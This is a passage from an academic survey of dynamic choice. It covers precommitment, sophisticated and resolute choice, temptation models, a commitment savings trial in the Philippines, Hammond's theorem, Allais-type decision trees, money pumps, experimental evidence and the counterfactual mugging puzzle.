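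Now suppose she can pay 1 today to remove the early reward. She would then have to wait for the 10, which is worth 5 to her today, so paying leaves her with 5 − 1 = 4 instead of 3. Paying is better by her present ranking because it leaves her fewer options. She would pay anything up to 2. The naive agent would refuse to pay, since she expects to get the 10 anyway.

This is the first of Strotz's two remedies, and he calls it precommitment. In his own example, he has his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could use the interest he would earn by getting the money sooner.

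The agent has to impose the restriction today, because tomorrow she will no longer want it. By then she would pay up to 1 to get the early reward back, so the restriction must hold even if she offers that much to have it removed. For the same reason, Odysseus, whose instructions Strotz quotes at the start of his paper, needed a crew that would disobey his later orders.

A penalty can work as well as a lock. If taking the 6 tomorrow incurs an immediate fine of 1.5, she will compare 4.5 with 5 and wait. She never pays the fine, so the arrangement is worth the full 5 to her today. But a fine of 0.5 is worse than none. She will compare 5.5 with 5, take the early reward and pay the fine, an outcome worth only 2.75 to her today.

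Strotz was puzzled that people don't precommit more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities. Suppose the 10 will never arrive with probability $q$, and the agent will find out tomorrow whether it is coming. If she is free to choose tomorrow, she will take the 6 whatever she learns, which is worth 3 today. If she pays for the lock, the expected value today is $5(1-q) - 1$, which is more than 3 only if $q$ is below 0.2. If $q$ is above 0.2, she should leave the 6 available, although she knows she will take it even if the 10 would have arrived.

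She also has to judge her own self-control accurately. If she thinks there is a probability $p$ that she will wait unaided, she values the free choice at $3 + 2p$ and declines to pay 1 for the lock if $p$ is above ½. If she thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of waiting but in fact has none, she will go without a lock she needs.

### Choosing the best plan one will follow

When an agent cannot bind herself in advance, she can use Strotz's second remedy, consistent planning, also called sophisticated choice. She rejects any plan she won't carry out and chooses the best of the rest. In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins gives two examples in which the agent again halves the weight of everything that is not immediate. In one, she can see a mediocre film today (worth 6), a good one next week (10) or a great one in two weeks (16). In the other, she owes a library fine of 10 today, which will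 grow to 15 next week and 25 the week after.

| | Naive agent's plan | What the naive agent does | What the sophisticated agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Wait for the great film | Sees the good film next week | Sees the mediocre film today |
| Fine | Pay 15 next week | Pays 25 in two weeks | Pays 10 today |

The naive agent plans to wait for the great film because today she values it at 8, the mediocre film at 6 and the good film at 5. Next week she will value the good film at 10 and the great one still at 8, so she will see the good film instead. The sophisticated agent foresees this, so she compares only the mediocre film with the good one and sees the mediocre film today. When facing the fine, the naive agent plans to pay 15 next week, which feels like 7.5 today. Next week she will prefer a delayed payment of 25, which will feel like 12.5, to paying 15 immediately. The sophisticated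 agent foresees that she will end up paying 25 if she waits, so she pays 10 now.

Accurate prediction saves her 15 in the library, but in the cinema it leads her to a film worth 6, while the naive agent sees one worth 10. She does worse in the cinema only by a ranking that doesn't discount the wait. By her ranking on the first day, which does discount it, her film is worth 6 and the naive agent's is worth 5.

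### Temptation that the agent resists

In these examples, removing an option helps only if the agent would otherwise have taken it. But someone on a diet may want to keep cake out of the house even if she is sure she wouldn't eat it. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that economists, especially Strotz, had discussed precommitment without dealing directly with self-control. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a model in which self-control is possible but unpleasant.

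The agent chooses a menu in the morning and eats from it at lunchtime. Each dish $x$ has a commitment value $u(x)$, which is what it is worth to her if it is the only dish available, and a temptation value $v(x)$, which measures the urge to eat it. A menu $A$ is worth

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

At lunchtime, a diner compromises between what she approves of and what she craves by picking the dish with the highest sum of commitment value and temptation value. The cost of self-control is the temptation value of the most tempting dish minus that of the dish she picks. If salad has a commitment value of 5 and a temptation value of 0, while cake has 2 and 2, she picks the salad, which totals 5 against the cake's 4, and the cost of self-control is 2.

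| Menu | What she eats | Highest $u + v$ | Highest $v$ | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cake | Cake | 4 | 2 | 2 |

She eats the salad in both of the first two cases, but when cake is also on the menu she loses 2 by resisting it. She would therefore give up as much as 2 to eat somewhere that serves only salad. Someone who judged menus only by predicting her own choices would value the menu with both at 5 if she expected to eat the salad and at 2 if she expected to eat the cake, but never at 3, as this woman does. So if she gives something up to avoid the cake, and also eats the salad whenever both are available, a fear of lapsing cannot explain why she avoids the cake.

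If the cake's temptation value rises to 4, its total is 6 against 5 for the salad, so she eats the cake, and the menu is worth 6 − 4 = 2. She resists the cake when its temptation value is below 3, and in that range each extra unit of temptation lowers the value of the menu by one. Above 3, she eats the cake and exercises no self-control, so the menu is worth 2 however strong the temptation is.

In the model, unused options can be bad in themselves rather than good, which violates Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse. Full maximisation can accommodate this, as it can other values that depend on the menu, by treating "salad while resisting cake" as a different outcome from "salad". This redescription has more content than most because it requires her choices to follow a pattern that Gul and Pesendorfer call Set Betweenness. If she likes menu $A$ at least as much as menu $B$,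 the combined menu must be no better than $A$ and no worse than $B$.

Set Betweenness follows from the assumption that only the most tempting option on a menu matters, so a second equally tempting cake does no harm. This assumption is debatable, because temptations might add up. Suppose they do, and crisps have a temptation value of 1. Salad with cake is then worth 3, salad with crisps 4, and all three together 2, which is worse than either smaller menu. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that cumulative temptation could violate their axiom, and say they exclude it to stay close to the standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2008) argue that the axiom rules out plausible kinds of temptation, some of which may matter in applications, and they propose other axioms instead.

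### Locked savings accounts in the Philippines

If people foresee their own present bias or dislike temptation, some of them should accept restrictions even when they get nothing else in return. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a rural bank on the island of Mindanao. They designed an account that barred withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount she had chosen. It paid 4 per cent interest, the same as an ordinary account, so a client who discounted exponentially and felt no temptation would have no reason to open one unless she wanted to keep the money from somebody else.

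The researchers surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and divided them at random into three groups. They assigned about half to receive an offer of the account. About a quarter got a visit with the same encouragement to save but no offer, in case the visit itself affected saving. The rest were a control group. Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account.

The survey also asked people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27 per cent were more impatient about the near choice, as a present-biased agent would be. Women who showed this pattern were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, although the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Among men, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The answers are noisy, since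 about 20 per cent of people were more impatient about the later choice.

After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. This was about 80 per cent of what clients had held at the start, but again significant only at the 10 per cent level. The comparison with the encouraged group is a better test of the account itself, and that difference was 288 pesos, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of clients whose savings grew by more than a fifth is less sensitive to a few large savers and gives a clearer result. The offer raised this share by 10 percentage points relative to the control group and by 6 relative to the encouraged group.

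The lock stopped people from withdrawing money but did not make them deposit any. Half of the accounts never held more than the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that some clients may have been sophisticated enough to want the account but not to use it. Only two of the 202 set up automatic transfers, though many clients rarely used the accounts the transfers would have come from. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary of the trial, estimates that about 10 per cent of the group assigned to be offered the account saved more because of it.

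A follow-up survey suggests that the clients were protecting money from others as well as from themselves. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Female Empowerment*, found that married women who had received the offer reported more say in household decisions, and that their households bought more durable goods typically used by women. Savings elsewhere in the household did not fall to compensate. A wife may therefore value the lock because it keeps money from her husband, a good reason to restrict access that has nothing to do with present bias. There was also some sign that the offer helped with self-control, since among women whose survey answers showed present bias, those who had received it were more likely to describe themselves as disciplined savers.

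The encouraged group had also set savings goals, so the goals alone cannot explain why clients offered the account were more likely to save more. But Ashraf and colleagues could not tell whether the limit on withdrawals, the locked money box that most account holders bought, or the labelling of the account for a particular purpose mattered most. *Creating Incentives to Save Among Microfinance Borrowers* describes a later product in Guatemala that let clients withdraw at any time. Clients set their own savings plans and the bank prompted them to make each deposit, but they faced no penalty for falling behind. The designers thought that many commercial banks would find it difficult or objectionable to bind their clients.

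### Whose ranking counts

Saving more is not necessarily better for the saver. Ashraf and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous, because people who lock up their money may need it. Even without emergencies, it is unclear what "better" means when a person's present and later selves disagree.

The agent who pays 1 to remove the early reward gains 1 by today's ranking, since she gets 4 instead of 3. By tomorrow's ranking she loses 1, because she will be waiting for a reward worth 5 when she could have had 6. Telling her to maximise doesn't resolve this, because maximisation requires a single utility function and she will have a different one tomorrow. She maximises today's by paying to remove the early reward and tomorrow's by taking it. The proof that backward induction finds the best plan doesn't help either, because it assumes that the same utilities apply throughout the tree.

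Sophisticated choice favours the agent's present preferences over her future ones. She judges every outcome by today's utilities and predicts tomorrow's choice much as she would predict another person's. That may be a reasonable way to decide what to do now, but it gives no guidance to a bank whose client wants her money back early. In the Philippine trial, the bank allowed early withdrawals for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area. It made these exceptions for clients whose circumstances had changed, but not for those who had merely become more eager to spend.

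One could instead take a weighted average of the two rankings. If today's ranking has weight $w$, the 6 gets a score of $3w + 6(1-w)$ and the 10 gets 5, so waiting is better if $w$ is above ⅓. But doubling all of today's numbers would lower the threshold to ⅕, so averaging has Witsenhausen's problem that utilities at different times have no common scale.

Strotz compares the problem to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each year the eldest decides how to divide the income, then dies, and the next brother takes over. The question of what the family wants has no clear answer, and Strotz thinks the question of what an individual wants over time is no easier. In practice, he would trust people to allocate resources among future dates, provided none is close. He would let Mr Smith decide now how to divide his spending between 1960 and 1970, if both are at least a couple of years away,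 because Mr Smith would then give neither date the extra weight he gives the present.

This proviso matters because people can also use commitment to act on present bias. Suppose the agent can have 6 now if she binds herself to repay 10 tomorrow. The repayment feels like 5 today, so the loan is worth 6 − 5 = 1 to her and she signs. A day earlier, she would have valued the same loan at 3 − 5 = −2. Strotz's proviso rules out the loan because the benefit is immediate, whereas a rule that today's self may always bind tomorrow's would permit it. Strotz notes that common law has often refused to enforce contracts in which people take on long-term obligations in exchange for immediate satisfaction.

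The proviso amounts to siding with the selves who are far from both rewards. In the original example, they all prefer the 10. They also outnumber the self who prefers the 6, but this is a weak argument for the 10, because starting the count earlier adds more of them. A better argument is that the 6's only advantage is being close, though the self who prefers it could reply that she is the one who has to wait.

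Gul and Pesendorfer avoid the conflict by denying that the agent's preferences change. In their model, her ranking of outcomes stays the same but she suffers from temptation, so removing a temptation makes her better off without harming any other self. The same behaviour can fit both accounts. Suppose the early reward of 6 has a commitment value of 3 and a temptation value of 3, and the later reward of 10 has a commitment value of 5 and no temptation value. With both rewards available, she takes the 6, and the menu is worth 6 − 3 = 3. With the early reward removed, it is worth 5. She therefore pays 1 for the lock, as the sophisticated agent does. In a later paper, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), they state that in finite settings their model covers all the behaviour that the model of changing preferences generates. An observer therefore cannot tell from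 the purchase alone whether the lock protects her from a temptation or lets one of her selves overrule another.

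## Whether an earlier plan gives a reason to act on it

An agent with a certain attitude to risk can want to lock herself out of an option even if her tastes will never change and nothing tempts her. She may judge a plan best at the start, then prefer to do something else once chance has removed some of the possibilities, although she values every outcome as she did before. Does having made the plan, or having run certain risks on the way, give her any reason to carry it out?

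Under full maximisation, an earlier plan gives no reason to act on it, because an agent using backward induction values a node only by what can still happen from there. The best-known defence of this way of choosing is a theorem about behaviour in decision trees.

### Hammond's theorem

As described earlier, Hammond requires that any two trees with the same feasible set lead to the same chosen consequences. We will call this condition invariance. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) combined it with separability, which requires an agent to choose in any subtree as she would if she faced that subtree alone. Hammond proved that if an agent meets both conditions in every finite tree, her preferences form an ordering (a transitive ranking that covers every pair of options) and satisfy the independence axiom. This axiom says that if she prefers gamble $P$ to gamble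 $Q$, she also prefers a chance of $P$ to the same chance of $Q$ when the remaining probability goes to a third gamble $R$ in both cases.

The proof of independence is short. Suppose the agent would choose $P$ over $Q$. Now put her in a tree where chance leads to that choice with probability $\alpha$, and to $R$ otherwise. By separability, she still chooses $P$ if she gets there, so the tree as a whole gives her

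$$\alpha P + (1-\alpha)R.$$

The only other plan in the tree would give her $\alpha Q + (1-\alpha)R$. A single choice between these two mixtures has the same feasible set as the tree, so by invariance she must pick the mixture with $P$ there too, which is what independence requires.

A similar argument shows that her preferences are transitive, if we leave ties aside. Suppose she would choose $x$ over $y$, and $y$ over $z$.

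- From all three she would not pick $y$. She could face the same three options as a choice between $z$ and a further choice from $x$ and $y$, and there she would take $x$.
- She would not pick $z$ either, since she could face a choice between $x$ and a further choice from $y$ and $z$, and there she would take $y$.
- She therefore picks $x$ from the three. In a tree that offers $y$ or a further choice from $x$ and $z$, she must end up with $x$, so she chooses $x$ over $z$.

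The proof uses separability each time it determines what she does at the later node. Without it, she could prefer $P$ to $Q$ when they are offered on their own and still take $Q$ in the tree, because the mixture with $Q$ looked better to her at the start. Independence would then not follow.

The theorem concerns behaviour, and the ordering is complete partly because Hammond assumes that the agent always finds some option acceptable. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, an online summary of the paper, adds that someone who found two options incomparable and picked one arbitrarily would act just like someone who thought them equally good. So the theorem does not show that an agent must be able to rank everything when she deliberates. In later work, Hammond derives an ordering and independence again, along with a version of the sure-thing principle, from a condition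 he calls prerationality. (The sure-thing principle holds that if an agent prefers one act to another whichever of two events occurs, she should prefer it when she doesn't know which will occur.)

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, restates the theorem to show what each kind of agent gives up. The argument also needs a rule for combining probabilities, so that an 11 per cent chance of reaching a 10/11 chance of a prize counts as a 10 per cent chance of the prize. An agent who accepts that rule but violates independence cannot always both satisfy separability and carry out the plan she judged best. When the two conflict, sophisticated agents give up the plan and resolute agents give up separability. Uzi Segal has developed theories that drop the rule for combining probabilities instead, but Etchart-Vincent points out that this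 makes calculations with decision trees difficult.

### An Allais tree

In 1953 Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence, though the principle looks harmless. They first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and most take the chance of $5 million. If a draw from 100 lottery tickets settles the outcome, the two options in each choice differ on only 11 tickets, and on those tickets the first choice offers the same prizes as the second.

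Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits this pattern. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities $u_1 \le u_2 \le u_3$,

$$REU = u_1 + r(p_2)(u_2 - u_1) + r(p_3)(u_3 - u_2),$$

where $p_2$ is the probability of getting at least $u_2$, and $p_3$ is the probability of getting $u_3$. If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with $r(p) = p^2$ is more cautious, because she gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability.

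Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. In the first pair, the cautious agent values the certain million at 1 and the gamble at 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In the second pair, she values the chance of $1 million at 0.11² = 0.0121 and the chance of $5 million at 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. She therefore chooses the certain million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second, which are the popular choices.

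The first pair can also be set out as a decision tree. With probability 0.89 she gets $1 million at once. Otherwise she reaches a node where she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At the start, the plan to take the million is worth 1 and the plan to take the gamble is worth 0.9901, so she plans to take the million. At the node, the million is still worth 1, but the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, so she now prefers the gamble.

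At the start, the gamble adds a 1 per cent risk of nothing to an otherwise certain million, which lowers its value to her by almost 0.02, while the 10 per cent chance of $5 million raises it by only 0.01. At the node, a 1/11 risk of nothing lowers its value by about 0.17, and the 10/11 chance of $5 million raises it by about 0.83. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would never face this conflict, because her preference for the gamble at the start is always 0.11 times as strong as at the node. She prefers it by 0.09 at the start and by about 0.82 at the node.

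| Agent with $r(p) = p^2$ | Plan at the start | Choice at the node | Value of the result, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The million | The gamble | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | The gamble | The gamble | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated, after paying 0.005 to remove the gamble | The million | The million | 0.995 |
| Resolute | The million | The million | 1 |

The naive and sophisticated agents act the same way if they are offered no way to bind their later choice, but only the sophisticated agent foresees what she will do. She would pay up to 0.0099 to remove the option of gambling. She would also pay to choose before learning whether she had reached the node, so Good's theorem about free information has no counterpart for her.

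Howard Raiffa made this point in 1968 with a two-stage Allais problem, as Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. The conflict can also appear in the tree for the second pair, where the agent gets nothing with probability 0.89 and otherwise faces the same choice. Frieda, an imaginary agent in Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), prefers the certain million when she reaches that choice, which agrees with her plan in the first tree but conflicts with her plan in the second. Since the later choice is the same in both trees, anyone with Allais's preferences who chooses separably must depart from their initial ranking in one of them.

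### Risks that the agent has already run

In 1989 Mark Machina replied to arguments like Hammond's by rejecting separability. In a passage that Thoma quotes, he holds that a risk someone has borne but that did not come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed". The risk is over, but it can still affect what the person wants next, as lunch affects what someone wants for dinner. At the node in the Allais tree, Machina's agent still compares whole gambles, including the 0.89 chance of a million that she has just missed. She still rates them at 1 and 0.9901, so she takes the certain million. She needs no willpower, because her preference at the node agrees with her plan.

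This makes choices depend on history in odd ways. Suppose two people with $r(p) = p^2$ face the same choice between the million and the gamble. The first had an 11 per cent chance of having to choose and the second had a 50 per cent chance, and each would otherwise have received the million. On Machina's view, the first should take the million and the second should gamble, because the risky plan is better, judged from the start, whenever the chance of having to choose is above about 22 per cent. Each person also has to decide when her decision tree began, since everyone has run many risks before any given choice and including more of them can change the answer.

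In *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, Rabinowicz (2020) defends a policy he calls wise choice. A wise agent works backwards through the tree, like a sophisticated one, but predicts her later choices by asking what she now prefers, supposing she reaches a given position by a given route. Her earlier acts, the options she passed up and the plan she adopted can all affect her answer, though wise choice doesn't determine whether they should. In the Allais tree, she asks what she now wants herself to do if the 0.89 chance fails. If she wants herself to take the million, she can count on doing so, but if she wants herself to gamble, she is in the same position as the sophisticated agent.

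Rabinowicz rejects both invariance and separability, but one could reject only invariance. Hammond opened his paper by calling it an almost unquestioned hypothesis that people value acts by their consequences, and Levi answered in a 1991 chapter that the theorem requires more than that hypothesis. Someone who settles a whole plan at once has options that someone choosing step by step lacks, because a person deciding now does not yet control her later choices. On this view, the sophisticated agent does nothing wrong when she ends up with a plan worth 0.9901, because the plan worth 1 would have been open to her only if she could have made both choices at once.

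Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, also give up invariance to defend Allais's preferences. They argue that someone who wants to eliminate risk or avoid regret should plan to take the certain million at the node in both trees, whatever she would choose between whole gambles in advance. By then the earlier risk has passed, and taking the million removes all the risk that remains. This is a good defence of Frieda, but it doesn't help the agent with $r(p) = p^2$, who could have certainty at the node and prefers to gamble. Her caution at the start must come from something other than a wish for certainty.

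### Resolute choice and the dead hand of the past

Edward McClennen's resolute agent is in a harder position than Machina's because she prefers the gamble when she reaches the node but takes the million anyway. Her approach is attractive because she carries out the plan she judged best without paying to bind herself to it.

One objection to following an earlier plan is that the agent may now prefer to do something else. Most philosophers accept what Michael Bratman calls the standard view, that whether an act is rational depends on how well it serves the agent's preferences when she acts. Otherwise, he warns, the "dead hand of the past" would rule her. Thoma tests two replies to this objection in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), using a case with no uncertainty in which someone on a coffee break can watch no television, one episode of a show, or two.

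| When | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode, then none, then two |
| After the first episode | Two episodes, then one, then none |
| Afterwards | One episode, then none, then two |

If she chooses sophisticatedly, she predicts that watching one episode will lead her to watch two, so she watches none. But at every moment she prefers one episode to none, so a resolution to stop after one would give her a better outcome, by all her rankings, than sophistication does.

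David Gauthier's reply begins with Hume's example of two farmers. B could help A harvest now, and A could help B later. Both would gain, but once A's harvest is in, A does better by not helping, and B foresees this and doesn't help either. Gauthier argues that A would do best by adopting a rule for deliberation under which he keeps an assurance whenever keeping it leaves him better off than if he had never given it. If B can count on that rule, B will help. Under the same rule for resolutions, the television watcher should stop after one episode, because without the resolution she would have watched none, and even when tempted she prefers one to none.

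Thoma answers that the farmers' preferences stay the same throughout, so one can ask which rule serves them best. But the television watcher's preferences change, and after the first episode the rule that serves her best is one that lets her watch a second. Gauthier later appealed to "vanishing point" preferences, which concern similar occasions in the future. Even when the watcher wants a second episode today, she may want to stop after one tomorrow, and Gauthier thinks she should follow that more distant preference on every occasion. Thoma replies that the tempted watcher would prefer a rule that makes an exception for today only. Instrumental rationality, which means taking good means to one's ends, does not require her to treat similar days alike.

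McClennen instead compares resolution to cooperation between the agent's earlier and later selves, all of whom prefer one episode to none. The comparison is awkward on either obvious view of those selves. If they are like separate people, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who returns from a rest to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field and expects help in return. If they are one person, she has changed her mind. A farmer would have no reason to insist on helping his neighbour with the harvest if the neighbour had taken a dislike to him and now preferred to work alone.

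Thoma suspects that a tempted person's preferences often misrepresent what she cares about. If the watcher wanted all along to get her work done, the work is her reason to stop after one episode, and her resolution gives her no further reason. The same idea can count against a plan. In an example Thoma takes from Chrisoula Andreou, a woman resolves to give birth without an epidural but asks for one during labour, and her later preference may better reflect what she cares about. Thoma finds one case where sticking to a ranking could matter in itself. Suppose the watcher's deeper desires permit her to rank one and two episodes either way but put both above none. Holding to one permissible ranking then keeps her from watching nothing, the only result her desires rule out, without changing what she ultimately wants. Thoma thinks few real temptations are like this.

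In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, the agent's preferences do not change. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She does not have to drink it to keep the money. But if she knows that she will have no reason to drink it in the afternoon, it is hard to see how she can intend to do so at midnight.

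Suppose the million adds 100 to her total and the illness subtracts 1. If the money has already arrived, she ends up with 99 if she drinks the toxin and 100 if she pours it away. Under Gauthier's rule, she instead compares 99 with the 0 she would have had without the intention, so she should drink. People who can be resolute in this way will do better overall, if the billionaire can read their intentions. But the drink itself only makes her ill for a day, and her only reason for taking it would be that she had planned to. Most people find this much less convincing than the case for keeping a resolution to stop after one episode.

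Bratman explains the difference by asking how the agent will feel when the plan is over. The television watcher will be glad if she stopped after one episode, because by then she will again prefer one episode to two. The toxin drinker will have no reason to be glad she drank, since she could have had the money without the illness. This test is plausible for temptation, but it helps less in the Allais tree. If the agent there departs from her plan and gambles, she will be glad with probability 10/11 and sorry otherwise. To apply the test, she would first have to weigh those two outcomes, and her earlier and later rankings disagree about how to weigh them.

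### Paying to lose an option

Critics of Allais's preferences rely more on wasted money than on broken plans. A money pump is a series of offers in which an agent pays for something she could have kept for free. In the simplest kind, the agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. She starts with apples, pays to swap them for cherries, pays to swap those for bananas, and pays again to get apples, so she ends up with what she had at the start and less money. Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends more careful versions in which the agent knows all the offers in advance. A related article, *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, applies this kind of argument to independence.

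The sophisticated agent in the Allais tree is open to this charge. If she pays 0.005 to remove the gamble, she gets 0.995 whatever happens. If she had declined to pay and then taken the million, she would have had 1 whatever happens. So her course of action is worse than another in every possible case.

R. A. Briggs raised an objection of this kind to Buchak's theory in 2015, and added that people who give up the sure-thing principle lose a way of simplifying their decisions. An expected utility maximiser can ignore the 89 tickets that give the same result whatever she does. The agent with $r(p) = p^2$ cannot, because those tickets determine whether she should plan to gamble, and in principle every other risk in her life could too. Buchak replied that these points do not show that such agents are irrational, though she accepted that they reveal drawbacks of her theory. The loss of simplicity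 is a real drawback, but it comes from caring about the overall shape of a gamble, and someone who cares about that may be willing to accept it.

The charge of waste is more serious. Teddy Seidenfeld's answer is that the better course was never available. The sophisticated agent knows she will gamble if she can, so "decline to pay, then take the million" is not something she can do. Thoma finds this unsatisfying, because only the agent's commitment to acting on her later preference puts the better course out of reach, and that commitment itself needs a defence. Whether it has one depends on which of her attitudes define her ends:

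- *Her ranking of the gambles still open to her.* Acting on that ranking at the node is then rational, but so is departing from a plan that served an end she no longer has.
- *Her ranking of the gambles open at the start.* Keeping to the plan is then rational, but she has no reason to choose separably.
- *Her ranking of outcomes alone.* A sure loss is then plainly a failure, because she ends up with a worse outcome in every case. But she can avoid the loss without changing her attitude to risk.

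Thoma imagines the Cookie Monster, who cares only about how many cookies it eats, deciding whether to give up 40 cookies for a coin toss that might win it 100. Either choice seems a reasonable way to pursue cookies. If a person's ends leave such choices open, it is not irrational for her to take an option she likes slightly less, as long as it is not absurdly risky or cautious. The agent in the Allais tree can therefore decline to pay and then either take the million at the node, against her preference there, or take the gamble, against her preference at the start. Either way, she avoids a sure loss.

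Thoma concludes that money pumps do not show that instrumental rationality requires independence (which she calls "separability"). Gustafsson's arguments face the same difficulty, because they assume that choice at a node depends only on what lies ahead, and a resolute agent rejects that assumption. But Thoma's argument gives little support to following plans either. If the agent can escape the pump by refusing to buy the lock and then gambling, the threat of a sure loss gives her no reason to do what she planned.

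An advocate of independence could reply that rankings of gambles are ends too. But Thoma points out that if they were, someone who badly wanted to know in advance what she would get could rationally prefer a certain outcome to a gamble that would turn out better in every case. A sure loss would then not show that she is irrational, or that the agent who pays for the lock is.

### What people do in experiments

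Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to find out how many people behave in each of these ways. Their design uses a pattern similar to Allais's. Suppose a student prefers £30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £50, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so she violates independence.

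She then faces a decision tree. She can leave at once with a 25 per cent chance of £30, sweetened by £1, or go on. If she goes on, she has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between £30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £50. A naive student goes on, intending to try for the £50, but takes the £30 if she gets there. Her overall chance of £30 is still 25 per cent, but she has lost the £1 sweetener. A sophisticated student foresees this and leaves at once. A resolute student goes on and tries for the £50 if she gets the choice.

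Fifty students at the University of York each saw twelve trees, in three sets of four, with payoffs from nothing to £150. Hey and Lotito recorded the students' choices and also had them bid for the right to play each tree, in sealed auctions among groups of five in which the winner paid the second-highest bid. They used the choices and bids together to estimate each student's preferences and type. Most students were either naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

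The classification is uncertain for individuals. It is meaningful only for people who violate expected utility theory, because the types otherwise behave alike. Answers in such experiments are also noisy. According to Hey and Lotito, people asked the same question twice give different answers about 25 to 35 per cent of the time. The number of people assigned to each type also depends on which types the researchers allow for. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, separate myopic people from naive ones, while Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, include expected utility maximisers as a separate type.

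Still, economists often assume sophistication when they model people with inconsistent preferences, so the scarcity of sophisticated students is awkward for them. Philosophers have sometimes doubted whether anyone could rationally choose resolutely, carrying out a plan when she would now prefer to do something else, but many students seem to have done something like this. They may instead have come to prefer what they had planned, as on Machina's account. We cannot tell which from their choices and bids alone.

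### Whether the past can be a reason

The question is therefore whether a past risk or plan can itself be a reason to act, even when it makes no difference to what the act will lead to. The case is strong for some past risks. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss an example from Peter Diamond in which someone has one indivisible good to give to Robbie or Bobbie, who have equal claims to it. Many people would toss a coin, because that gives each of them a chance. Suppose the coin lands in Bobbie's favour. The sensible thing is then to give Bobbie the good, because Robbie has already had his chance. But if the giver considers only what can still happen, she still has one good and two equal claims, so she should toss again, and then again after that.

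Other past risks seem not to matter. In a case adapted from Daniel Ellsberg, a ball is drawn from 90, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or green in unknown proportions. Someone who dislikes unknown chances would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of 1/3, than on black, whose chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3. She then learns that the ball is not green. The chance of red could now be anything from 1/3, if there are no green balls, to 1, if there are no black ones. She preferred red because she knew its chance, and she no longer does. If she kept to her plan only because it had once given her a known chance, she would be ignoring what she has learned. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that the past matters in Diamond's case and not in Ellsberg's.

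The cases differ because the coin toss gave Robbie a fair chance, and it remains true afterwards that he had one. One could include this in the outcome, as "Bobbie gets the good after a fair draw", which would make the choice separable again, but one would still have to explain why the draw matters. In Diamond's case, fairness explains this. Machina's agent needs to explain why the 0.89 chance of a million that she missed still matters. She has nothing left from that chance, and it wronged nobody. Unless she can say what it did for her, she has no evident reason to pass up a gamble she would otherwise take.

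The toxin puzzle suggests that having intended to do something is not by itself a reason to do it. A plan looks more like a reason when other people have relied on it, as B relied on A's assurance, or when the agent's deeper desires leave several courses open and she needs to keep to one. If a plan can have authority beyond these cases, the resolute agent is right to take the million, and valuing her node at the 1.65 she could get from gambling omits something relevant to what she should do there.

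## Acts and plans when choices are predicted or forgotten

The agent in the Allais tree departs from her plan because of her attitude to risk. But even if an agent maximises expected utility and her utilities never change, the best plan can include an act that is not the best one when the time comes. This can happen if somebody has predicted her choices or if she cannot remember them. The proof that backward induction finds the best plan assumed that neither was the case.

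### A request for $100 after the coin has landed

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines an honest and very accurate predictor called Omega, which tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. She hears about the arrangement only after the toss, when Omega tells her the coin landed tails.

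Before the toss, the plan to pay is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950, and the plan to refuse is worth nothing. But once Omega has asked, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. The agent values money the same way throughout, and she is right to be certain that the coin landed tails. If Omega's prediction is imperfect and is right with probability $r$, the plan to pay is still better whenever $r$ is above 0.505.

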